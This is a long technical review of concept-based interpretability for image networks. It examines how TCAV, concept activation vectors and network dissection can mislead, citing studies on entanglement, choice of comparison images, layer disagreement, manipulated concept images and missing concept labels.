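Kim and colleagues applied the method to all the main layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception v3. Many results were unsurprising, such as red being important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In one middle layer, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

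The result for dumbbells is more useful because it confirmed a suspected flaw. Other researchers had generated images to activate a network's dumbbell unit, and the images showed an arm along with the dumbbell. This suggested that the network had learned to associate dumbbells with the arms holding them, but the evidence was an impression from a few pictures. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine and found that "arms" scored higher for the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried.

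The tests also covered concepts of gender and race, which were not among the networks' class labels. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For ping-pong balls, the scores supported an earlier finding by other researchers that the class was strongly associated with a particular race. The signal for race became stronger towards the output, while textures such as stripes affected the score in earlier layers.

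These results show that a network can become sensitive to people's gender or race without labels for them if, for instance, aprons appear more often on women in its training photographs. The scores do not measure how many photographs the network misclassifies as a result. They also depend on the CAV isolating gender from whatever else differs between the two sets of pictures, which is often hard to ensure.

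In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tried the method on adversarial images, which are altered to make a network give the wrong answer. One kind was close to random noise, and the other was a photograph of something else with changes too small to see. The network classified both kinds as zebras with at least 99% confidence, but their TCAV scores for textures had a different distribution from those of real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could serve as a warning, but say this may not be enough for a defence.

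### A test with known captions

For most of these results, nobody knows independently what the network relies on, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could find out approximately. It contained photographs from three classes (zebras, cabs and cucumbers), each with a caption written at the bottom. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced some or all of the correct captions.

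The researchers trained four networks on versions with different amounts of this noise. Each network could learn to recognise the picture, read the caption or do both. To see which it did, they tested it on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the picture. They then trained one CAV on images of each class and another on captions with all other pixels shuffled, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy results.

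For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one whose training captions were always right, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. The scores therefore matched the networks' behaviour in both classes.

This is the paper's best evidence that the scores measure what a network uses. But the test was small, with four networks and two competing concepts, both of which the researchers knew in advance. Accuracy on photographs without captions is also an imperfect measure of what a network relied on, because such photographs are unlike anything in its training data.

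The same networks provided a comparison with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output for one image. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk looked at photographs with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Each person did six four-image tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They rated themselves "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

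A result of 52% across 300 tasks is well within the range of chance. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other did not. Kim and colleagues did not show these people any TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence that the maps were hard to read, but it does not measure how well people would understand a CAV.

### A model for diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can damage sight. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base their grade on visible signs such as scars from laser treatment and microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels. The researchers trained CAVs for these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

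For grade 4, the scores agreed with medical practice, with high scores for the relevant signs and a low score for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, they were high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also fairly high for a type of aneurysm abbreviated as HMA. Doctors associate HMA with a higher grade, and it appears more often in grade 2 images than in grade 1 images. The network also often assigned grade 2 to grade 1 patients. After seeing the results, the expert said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

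The expert could compare the TCAV scores with her own rules for diagnosis without knowing how the network works, and she could identify a plausible source of its errors. But the scores don't fully explain why the network chose grade 2. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the network's score for grade 1, which by itself should make grade 1 more likely. To cause the error, HMA would have to raise the network's score for grade 2 by more, and TCAV scores don't measure the size of the effect. Testing this would require comparing the sizes of the effects on both grades, or editing HMA out of the photographs and checking whether the predicted grade changes.

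### Answers to chosen questions

Kim and colleagues' method returns a number for each combination of concept, class and layer that an analyst chooses, but it doesn't describe the rest of the layer, whereas network dissection covers every unit.

An analyst could automate tests of every concept against every class, but the results would not be a catalogue of the layer. The 1,197 concepts in Broden and the 1,000 classes in ImageNet would produce about 1.2 million scores per layer. At a significance threshold of 2.5%, about 30,000 would pass by chance even if no concept affected any class, so the threshold would have to be far stricter. The scores would also overlap, because CAVs for related concepts point in similar directions, and they would not show how much of a class score depends on untested directions.

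The method is better suited to auditing, where people already know which concepts should not matter. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) uses CAVs to examine programs that grade spoken English tests. The researchers tested attributes that should not affect a grade, including gender, age and first language. They treat an attribute as a possible source of bias only if a classifier can recover it from the activations and the attribute's direction lines up with the direction that changes the grade.

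Such an audit depends on knowing what to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artefacts planted in the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they report that concept activation was ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

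## Why concept activation vectors can mislead

People might draw three different conclusions from a high TCAV score for "striped" and "zebra". The first is that stripes are decodable from the layer, meaning that a classifier can tell from the activations whether an image has them. The second is that the zebra score is sensitive to stripes, so adding stripes to a photograph would change that score. The third is that the network represents stripes as people do, as a single property shared by zebras and shirts and separate from colour or shape.

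A layer can contain a concept that the network never uses. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of this. Ravichander and colleagues recovered properties from a network's activations with high accuracy even when the properties were irrelevant to its task. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations and often found that the predictions did not change. TCAV does test the CAV's effect on the class score, but we can learn about stripes from the result only if the CAV points towards stripes and nothing else.

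### The choice of comparison images

The comparison images shape a CAV as much as the concept images do. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which images the analyst happens to draw. For the simplest kind of CAV, the difference between the two sets' average activations, they derive its mean and covariance:

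mean = μ_c − μ_r

covariance = Σ_c ÷ n_c + Σ_r ÷ n_r

Here μ_c is the average activation over all the concept images the analyst could have drawn, Σ_c describes how much those activations vary, and n_c is the number of images the analyst drew. The subscript r marks the same quantities for the comparison images.

Collecting more images cannot correct a poor choice of comparison, because the number of images does not appear in the first formula. In the earlier two-unit example, striped images averaged (4, 5), and comparing them with random photographs gave the CAV (0.6, 0.8). If the analyst instead compares them with pictures of other textures, which average (4, 1), the difference is (0, 4) and the CAV is (0, 1). For a class score with gradient (−2, 1), the sensitivity is −0.4 along the first CAV and 1 along the second. Changing only the comparison images therefore reverses the result, from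 stripes counting against the class to stripes counting for it.

Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem with a 50-layer ResNet that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. CAVs trained against random images were only 50 to 65% accurate. Training against images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings then often resembled each other more than they resembled any other CAV. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with all the others.

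A shared comparison set can cause this by itself. If images with regular structures, irregular structures and no structures form three groups at equal distances from one another, the two CAVs run from the no-structure corner of an equilateral triangle to the other two. The angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5, although the regular and irregular groups are no closer to each other than to the third. Both CAVs may also partly encode vascular structures of any kind. In either case, "regular" is a poor description of the direction.

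The TCAV scores did not show this problem. The irregular signs had high scores for malignant images, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers whichever comparison set was used. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores. Agreement with medical knowledge, which Kim and colleagues found in their retinopathy network, is therefore weaker support for a CAV than it seems.

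### How many images and how many runs

In the second formula, if both sets vary equally and each has 50 images, the variance is proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Raising the comparison set to 500 images lowers this to 0.022, but it can't fall below 0.02 without more concept images, which are usually harder to collect.

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, with the concept images held fixed, the variance due to the comparison images shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. Ten times as many comparison images therefore cut this variance to a tenth, and the typical deviation to about a third. Experiments with 10 to 300 images per CAV confirmed the result, and the rate was the same for several ways of fitting a CAV.

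In many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first as the researchers added comparison images, then levelled off even as they added more. They attribute this to photographs with sensitivities so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips their signs. All the photographs share one CAV, so many of these signs can flip together.

Suppose 40 of 200 zebra photographs are borderline in this way and flip as a group. The score then jumps between, say, 0.6 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, whereas a larger comparison set in a single run may not help. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise analysts who need a stable direction to use as many comparison images as possible and take the difference of means. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the available images among several runs of modest size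 and averaging the results.

These steps make a result repeatable, but it can still be wrong because the runs all use the same set of concept images. Repeating the analysis with an independently collected set would better test both decodability and sensitivity.

### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it picks up a second concept, as the one for "CEO" did with pinstripes. To study this, they generated images of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network, a small one in the second, and almost complete agreement in the third.

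Nicolson and colleagues then examined the class "striped triangles". In the network trained on independent combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. This network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they thought the network was unlikely to use colour and called the score misleading.

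That conclusion is plausible but not certain. If every red shape is a triangle, a network can treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Pictures of red striped squares would help settle the question, but the TCAV score can't, because a step along the "red" CAV also moves partly towards "triangle".

Entanglement also occurs in photographs. Rane and colleagues describe a study by Erogullari and colleagues of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers pushed an image generator along the "necktie" direction, the faces also gained features such as moustaches.

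Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. In the generated images, a shape could have only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosines, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Position can also become part of a CAV. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate, which suggests that the dark borders were unevenly placed in the original examples.

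A classifier can still largely decode a concept that is entangled with another. For example, it can find red shapes in images where red and triangles go together, and the class score is also sensitive to the direction it learns. But the label "red" is wrong for that direction, so it doesn't support the claim that the network represents red as people do, because people can tell red from triangular.

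### Layers that disagree

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and different layers can give opposite answers. For the class "solid red squares", Nicolson and colleagues found that crosses counted in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the next. The CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so inaccurate CAVs do not explain the conflict.

They measured how often this happens by checking whether a concept's significant scores from different layers fell on the same side of the score for random CAVs. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for the generated shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so layers usually agreed. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 23% of class-concept pairs in the generated data and 14% in ImageNet.

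The mathematics gives a reason to expect some disagreement between CAVs in different layers. Two are equivalent only if a step along the earlier one always produces the same step along the later one. Suppose a step raises a unit's sum by 1 before ReLU sets negative values to zero. The output rises from 2 to 3 if the sum was 2, but stays at 0 if the sum was −4, so no single step in the next layer can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact equivalence requires the layers in between to compute a linear function, apart from a component that repeats after each step along the CAV. They consider this unlikely in practice.

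Testing several layers, as recommended, is sensible, but it doesn't show which layer's result to trust when the results conflict. Adding a cross to an image has one effect on the class score, whatever layer the analyst studies. Changing the image and measuring that effect would test sensitivity to the concept directly.

### Scoring all the concepts together

Rane and colleagues argue that many of these errors come from testing concepts one at a time. Their method, ICON, takes all the listed concepts together with the outcome the network should predict, and divides a layer's variance among them:

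Σₖ Imp(cₖ) + U = 1

Imp(cₖ) is the share of the variance credited to concept k or to the outcome, and U is the share that neither the concepts nor the outcome explains.

Partial least squares finds a mixture of concepts and a mixture of units that vary together as strongly as possible, subtracts this pair, and repeats the search on what remains. The computer then divides the variance of each mixture among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones did not explain. If sex comes first and explains 30% of a mixture, income alone explains 12%, and the two together explain 31%, then sex gets 30% and income gets 1%.

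To test this, Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks on simulated images. Of the 100 concepts in the simulation, 85 had no influence on the images, so their true importance was zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. Raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the importance that ordinary linear classifiers gave the irrelevant ones by 8 to 12, and the importance that ICON gave them by at most 1.2. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with CAVs is not quite fair, because true importance in this test was a share of variance, like ICON's scores but unlike TCAV's.

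A second test used a VGG network for skin cancer, trained without any images containing a microscope lens. The researchers pasted a lens into some of the test images, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. Linear classifiers assigned it up to 12%, and the CAV scores stayed high and drifted. Rane and colleagues count all these higher figures as errors, since the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. But a network can react to something absent from its training images, for instance if a dark ring resembles something familiar. Some of the CAV scores might therefore reflect real sensitivity to the lens, even though they do not reveal a learned shortcut.

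The best evidence for ICON comes from brain scans. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON identified sex as the main concept behind its predictions. Linear classifiers identified sex but also several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

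ICON produces short lists partly because of its rule for assigning variance that concepts share. If a network used both sex and income, income could still get almost no credit. The scores also describe what makes up a layer, not how the output responds to a change, although the two are closer at the output itself. In the skin-cancer networks, nine artefacts and nine diagnoses together left about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained. This suggests that the list is inadequate, but it doesn't show whether concepts are missing from the list or the network encodes listed concepts nonlinearly.

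### When a good classifier points the wrong way

Even with well-chosen images and uncorrelated concepts, the direction that best separates two sets can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Here are four photographs in a layer with two units:

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
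| Striped, bright | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Stripes raise unit A by 1 and leave unit B unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Brightness raises both units by 4. A classifier using only A would confuse bright plain images with striped ones, but subtracting B from A cancels the brightness and separates striped images from plain ones perfectly. A support vector machine therefore returns the direction (0.71, −0.71) rather than (1, 0).

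Suppose the class score is A + 2B. Adding stripes raises the score by 1, but the sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1. The difference of means gives the right answer here, because the striped images average (3, 2) and the plain ones (2, 2), a difference of (1, 0).

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls the classifier's direction a decoding direction, because it reads the concept out, and calls the direction in which the concept shifts the activations an encoding direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the encoding direction for CAVs. Its pattern-based CAV is the covariance between each unit's activation and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this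 points the same way as the difference of means that Martin recommended. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting concepts in images, also uses the difference of means, citing Martin and Weller's finding that it is more robust to perturbations than classifier-based CAVs.

Pahde and colleagues tested the idea with images in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. The change in activations gave them the concept's true direction for each image. In every convolutional layer of a VGG network, on three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from support vector machines, although the support vector machines were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

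They also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class, so that an accurate network had to use it. They measured how far TCAV scores lay from the neutral 0.5. In two of three networks, pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance and classifier-based CAVs did not. This measure ignores the sign, so a score of 0 would count as perfect even though it means that the network treats the part as evidence against its own class. In the third network, a ResNet, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. That result may be weak evidence about the CAVs, because a ResNet does little more than averaging and a weighted sum after its last convolutional layer, which pushes any TCAV score towards 0 or 1.

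A more practical test was to retrain networks so that their output no longer changed along the CAV for an unwanted artefact. Before retraining, timestamps accounted for 62% of the evidence behind VGG's output, according to a method that traces the output back to the pixels. Retraining reduced this to 55% with a support vector machine's CAV and to 26% with a pattern-based CAV. The other two networks improved much less on this measure with any CAV.

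Pattern-based CAVs do not solve entanglement. Suppose three quarters of the striped photographs in the table are bright, but only a quarter of the plain ones are. The averages become (4, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference, (3, 2), mixes brightness with stripes. The classifier's direction would stay the same. The scores for pattern-based CAVs also stayed high in Rane and colleagues' microscope test.

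The choice therefore depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. A classifier gives better evidence that a concept is decodable, and Pahde and colleagues recommend it for deciding whether an image contains the concept. A pattern-based CAV is a better starting point for measuring sensitivity, provided nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of images.

### Concepts without a single direction

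Some concepts may not correspond to any direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network is trained to separate its classes, not the concepts those classes share. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1) in a layer, zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but none can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups average (0, 0).

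Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They measure how densely the examples surround a point h:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, concept examples) − average of κ(h, other examples)

The function κ increases as two points get closer, so ρ is positive where concept examples predominate. In practice, the boundary comes from a support vector machine that allows curves. A curved boundary suits concepts whose examples form several groups, which Mikriukov and colleagues found is often the case.

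A class's score is then the share of its images that fall inside the region. If all zebra photographs lie in the region for stripes, the score is 1, even if the later layers ignore stripes completely. Concept regions thus improve the evidence that a concept can be decoded from a layer, but unlike TCAV scores, they do not test whether the class output is sensitive to it. They also do not show whether the network has a general concept of stripes, since the tiger and zebra clusters might have nothing in common except the label the analyst gave them.

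### Altered concept images

Someone can also manipulate the results deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept images can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look important, without changing the network. In their examples, the altered images made stripes look irrelevant to classifying zebras and corgis look important to classifying honeycombs. The images also misled a second method that relies on concept examples, and they had some effect on networks other than the one used to make them.

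This kind of tampering makes the reported score false without changing what a classifier could decode from genuine images or what the network's output is sensitive to. Repeating the test with the same concept images would not expose it. Brown and Kvinge conclude that safety-critical uses require securing the interpretation process as well as the network. For an audit with CAVs, that means controlling where the concept images come from, or having a second analyst repeat the test with images from an independent source.

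## What a fixed list of concepts misses and mislabels

Better example images can improve a test of a chosen concept, but they can't reveal a feature that nobody put on the list. Network dissection labels each unit with the best match from a list of 1,197 concepts, so it can go wrong in two ways when a unit responds to something that isn't listed. If no listed concept overlaps the unit's active area well enough, the unit gets no label, which is an omission. If a listed concept happens to pass the cut-off, the unit gets that concept's name, which is a nearest-label error. Nearest-label errors are harder to spot because they look the same as correct labels, while an omission leaves the unit visibly unlabeled.

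### Labels that are close but wrong

Mu and Andreas found examples of the second error when they replaced single labels with formulas. The best single label for unit 106 of their scene-trained ResNet is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. Besides bullrings, the formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and it excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general.

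Another unit got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit detects vertical rails, which nobody had outlined in Broden. A longer formula can't fully solve this problem because rails are only a part of each listed object, so the formula would wrongly predict a response to a cradle with solid sides.

Zhou and colleagues report similar cases. One GoogLeNet unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to jets and white ellipsoids. In AlexNet, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while network dissection labelled it "crosswalk". If the people were right, the unit should also respond to blinds and shelves, which a reader would not expect from the label "crosswalk".

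IoU alone does not show in which way a label is wrong. La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting it together with other measures, two of which help here:

activation coverage = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x)|

detection accuracy = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |L(x)|

M(x) and L(x) are again the unit's mask and the labelled pixels. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's active area that lies inside the label. Detection accuracy is the share of the labelled area where the unit is active. The pixel counts below are invented:

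| Unit responds to | Label | Active pixels | Labelled pixels | Overlap | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fields | bullring | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 5% | 83% | 0.05 |
| Stool legs | chair | 60 | 1,000 | 50 | 83% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Vertical rails | cradle | 500 | 500 | 48 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |

The labels "bullring", "chair" and "cradle" all have the same IoU. "Bullring" is too narrow, so its activation coverage is low and its detection accuracy is high. Coverage is high and accuracy is low for "chair", which is too broad. Both measures are low for "cradle" because the unit responds to something else that tends to appear in the same place as cradles.

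### Blind spots that the researchers named themselves

Zhou and colleagues list several possible biases in their method. It won't identify units for concepts that are missing from Broden, including ones that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. It may overlook a unit that detects something more specific than any entry, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and it can't identify a concept that several units represent jointly. A unit's enlarged activation map may also be misaligned with the image by a few pixels.

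Suppose a unit outlines stool legs perfectly. If stool legs make up 3% of the area labelled "chair", the unit's IoU with "chair" is 0.03 and it gets no label. If they make up 5%, the IoU is 0.05 and the unit counts as a chair detector. The same unit can therefore be left out or given the nearest label, depending on how many other chairs the photographs contain.

An analyst can use concept activation vectors to test a concept without naming it or outlining it in images. A few dozen photographs are enough to test the corners of rooms, but the analyst has to think of corners first. Kim and colleagues accept that no interpretation will cover every human concept, and they leave finding concepts automatically to future work. They also suggest that studying a network with superhuman performance might help people improve their own abilities. But if people supply all the concepts, the method can only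 show them how concepts they already have affect the network's output.

Nearest-label errors can also occur with CAVs when an analyst ranks several concepts. In Kim and colleagues' test of the dumbbell class, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. If the network relied on hands or gym clothes, "arms" could still come first because they had not tested a closer concept.

### How much of the error comes from missing words

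The ratings by Mechanical Turk workers are the most direct measurement of how good the labels are. Network dissection's labels did worst in AlexNet's first layer, where workers approved 37% of them, compared with 82% of the human phrases. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, the gap was 20 percentage points. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the concept list, because Broden's colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of the units there.

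We can check this using Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type of unit. The last column below shows each type's share of the layer's gap between human and automatic labels, weighted by the number of units. It leaves out a few small groups.

| Type of unit | Units | Human phrases approved | Dissection labels approved | Share of the layer's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, colours | 36 | 92% | 44% | 66% |
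| Layer 1, textures | 19 | 68% | 26% | 30% |
| Layer 5, colours | 12 | 100% | 67% | 11% |
| Layer 5, textures | 23 | 96% | 39% | 35% |
| Layer 5, objects | 114 | 90% | 75% | 46% |
| Layer 5, scenes | 21 | 81% | 86% | −3% |

The last layer fits the idea that missing words are to blame. Broden has only 47 textures, and texture labels did badly. It has 468 scenes, and the automatic scene labels did slightly better than the human ones. (In the fourth layer, however, workers approved only 29% of the scene labels, although the list was the same. That layer had just 14 scene units.)

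The gap is harder to explain for colours. Broden has all eleven basic colour names, yet colour units account for two thirds of the gap in the first layer. Some of these units may respond to a particular shade or to a border between two colours, neither of which has an entry. The scoring rule could also be responsible. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't pass the usual thresholds, so even a perfect detector for it wouldn't get the right label.

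Each unit in a network's final layer stands for one output category, so its correct label is known. The "kitchen" unit, for example, should be labeled "kitchen". *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used these known labels to test network dissection on an 18-layer ResNet trained on 365 scene categories. Broden contains the exact names of 267 of these categories, and network dissection correctly named 117 of the 267 corresponding units (43.8%). It failed on the other 150 even though the right names were available. It could not have correctly named the remaining 98 units, because Broden has no exact entry for their categories.

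Across all 365 units, there are 248 failures, and missing words can explain at most 98 of them, or 40%. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which uses an image-text model to match units to words, named 155 of the 267 units correctly with the same images and list, so the matching procedure is part of the problem. The test is strict because it counts near-synonyms as errors, and output units for whole scenes may not be typical of units in hidden layers. Still, the result suggests that a longer list alone would leave many wrong labels.

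### What an unlabelled unit could mean

A unit may have no label because of one of the blind spots above, or because it responds to nothing coherent. Mu and Andreas mention that the activity their formulas left unexplained may also include errors. For example, a river unit may also respond to wet roads, which lowers its IoU even though "river" is on the list.

A rough calculation suggests that most unlabelled units are coherent. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, people found acceptable descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. According to MIT's results page, network dissection labelled 102 units in the same layer of another scene-trained AlexNet. If the two networks are alike, people could describe what the strongest responses of at least 92 of the 154 unlabelled units have in common.

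Other methods can narrow down the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can predict a unit's activation from example images. This distinguishes a coherent unit without a name from an incoherent one. Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of units can show that a listed concept is spread over several units. But neither method would find a concept that is both unlisted and spread over several units, since the first examines single units and the second needs labels.

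### Shares of units, entries and activity

Reports use several percentages to describe how much of a network a list covers. On MIT's page, 40% of the units have a label, but those labels match only 64 of the list's 1,197 entries, or 5%. Adding a thousand entries for stars and galaxies to Broden would lower the share of the list matched to about 3% without any change to the network.

A third kind of percentage measures how much of the network's activity or output the list accounts for. La Rosa and colleagues' activation coverage measures this for one unit. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured it for the decisions of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places. Its list was 112 common objects and parts from the ADE photographs in Broden. It trained a weighted sum to predict the network's answer from which of the 112 appear in each photograph.

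When the network only had to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to reproduce 95.7% of its answers. With 16 groups of scenes, the list reproduced only 46.2%, and it never reproduced the network's answer for seven of the groups, including the group for mountains, deserts and sky. Using all the network's own final features on the same photographs, the researchers could reproduce at most 97.7% of the answers for the first task and 78.0% for the second.

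To fill the gap, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a few unnamed directions. Adding eight raised the result for the 16 groups from 46.2% to more than 75%. When they added four, the photographs at one end of one direction showed castle-like buildings, and those at one end of another showed people eating. Broden may already have labels for some of what these directions captured, because the researchers used only concepts that appeared in at least 150 of their training photographs.

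The result was worse for a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. A list of 112 bird attributes reproduced 26.6% of its answers. The list reproduced only 29.4% of the answers from a second network, which was built to identify birds from those attributes.

These percentages do not show that a network uses the listed concepts. The word "sky" predicts the answer "outdoors" even if the network relies on the brightness of the light. The percentages also depend on the question, since the same list accounts for 96% of the answers to a coarse question but less than half of those to a finer one.

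None of the three kinds of percentage measures how complete a catalogue is. Measuring completeness would require dividing the number of features found by the number the network represents, and a method that can only find listed concepts cannot count unlisted ones. Some later methods look for features first and name them afterwards.

### Whether Broden favours networks trained on scenes

Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, but this may be partly due to the concept list, Broden. All of Broden's scene entries and many of its object entries come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the categories of Places overlap heavily with Broden, while ImageNet's class names are missing from it.

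Nearest-label errors could lower the count of unique detectors for networks trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and Weng count 118 breeds of dog and 59 species of bird among ImageNet's classes. If twenty units each detect a different breed and all get the label "dog", they add only one unique detector, whereas twenty units for different kinds of room could add twenty, because Broden labels the rooms separately.

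Bau and colleagues' explanation is that detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes, and one result supports it. Even counting only object detectors, a ResNet trained on Places had more unique detectors, so the extra detectors are not all for scenes. But the objects on the list are largely those people outlined in photographs of rooms and streets, so this comparison may favour Places too. A count using a list with as many dog breeds as kinds of room would help to separate the two explanations, but neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report one.

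Mu and Andreas conclude that whether interpretable units go with good performance depends on which concepts one searches for. Their scene network tended to be more accurate when units with a high IoU were active, with a correlation of 0.31. They repeated the analysis on a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, using a list of common words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap, and the correlation reversed to −0.60. Units that matched these simple concepts well often relied on crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

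### Changing the probe dataset

The probe dataset determines both which concepts are on the list and which pictures stand for them. To see how much this matters, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied network dissection twice to the same scene network. They used only the ADE photographs in Broden the first time and only the Pascal photographs the second time. They compared the labels of 123 units that passed the cut-off with both. The main text of the paper counts 60 units with very different labels, and the appendix counts 69. Here are some examples:

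| Unit | Best label with ADE | Best label with Pascal | IoU with ADE | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 104 | cradle | bus | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |

The researchers considered "runway" and "airplane" similar enough not to count as a disagreement, but they did count "car" and "bus".

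They also checked whether polysemantic units could explain the disagreements. Only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels, so they concluded that polysemanticity was not the reason. But this check can miss polysemantic units, because a unit can't score on a label that a dataset doesn't use. ADE's label for a bus is "autobus", and the listed ADE scores for "bus" are 0.0 even for units that respond to cars. A unit that responds to both cradles and buses would therefore not be counted as polysemantic.

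Some of the disagreements may instead be nearest-label errors. Unit 104 is labeled "cradle" in one dataset and "bus" in the other, and Mu and Andreas's formula for vertical rails contains both objects. Washing machines and bicycles both have a large round part. If a unit responds to rails or circles, its label in each dataset will be whichever listed object contains them. This is a guess from the labels alone, and confirming it would require looking at the images.

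CAVs also changed between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The CAVs detected their concepts well within their own dataset, but the average cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was only 0.078. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. A CAV also depends on what else varies in its training images, so the low cosine does not necessarily mean that the network represents the concepts differently in the two datasets.

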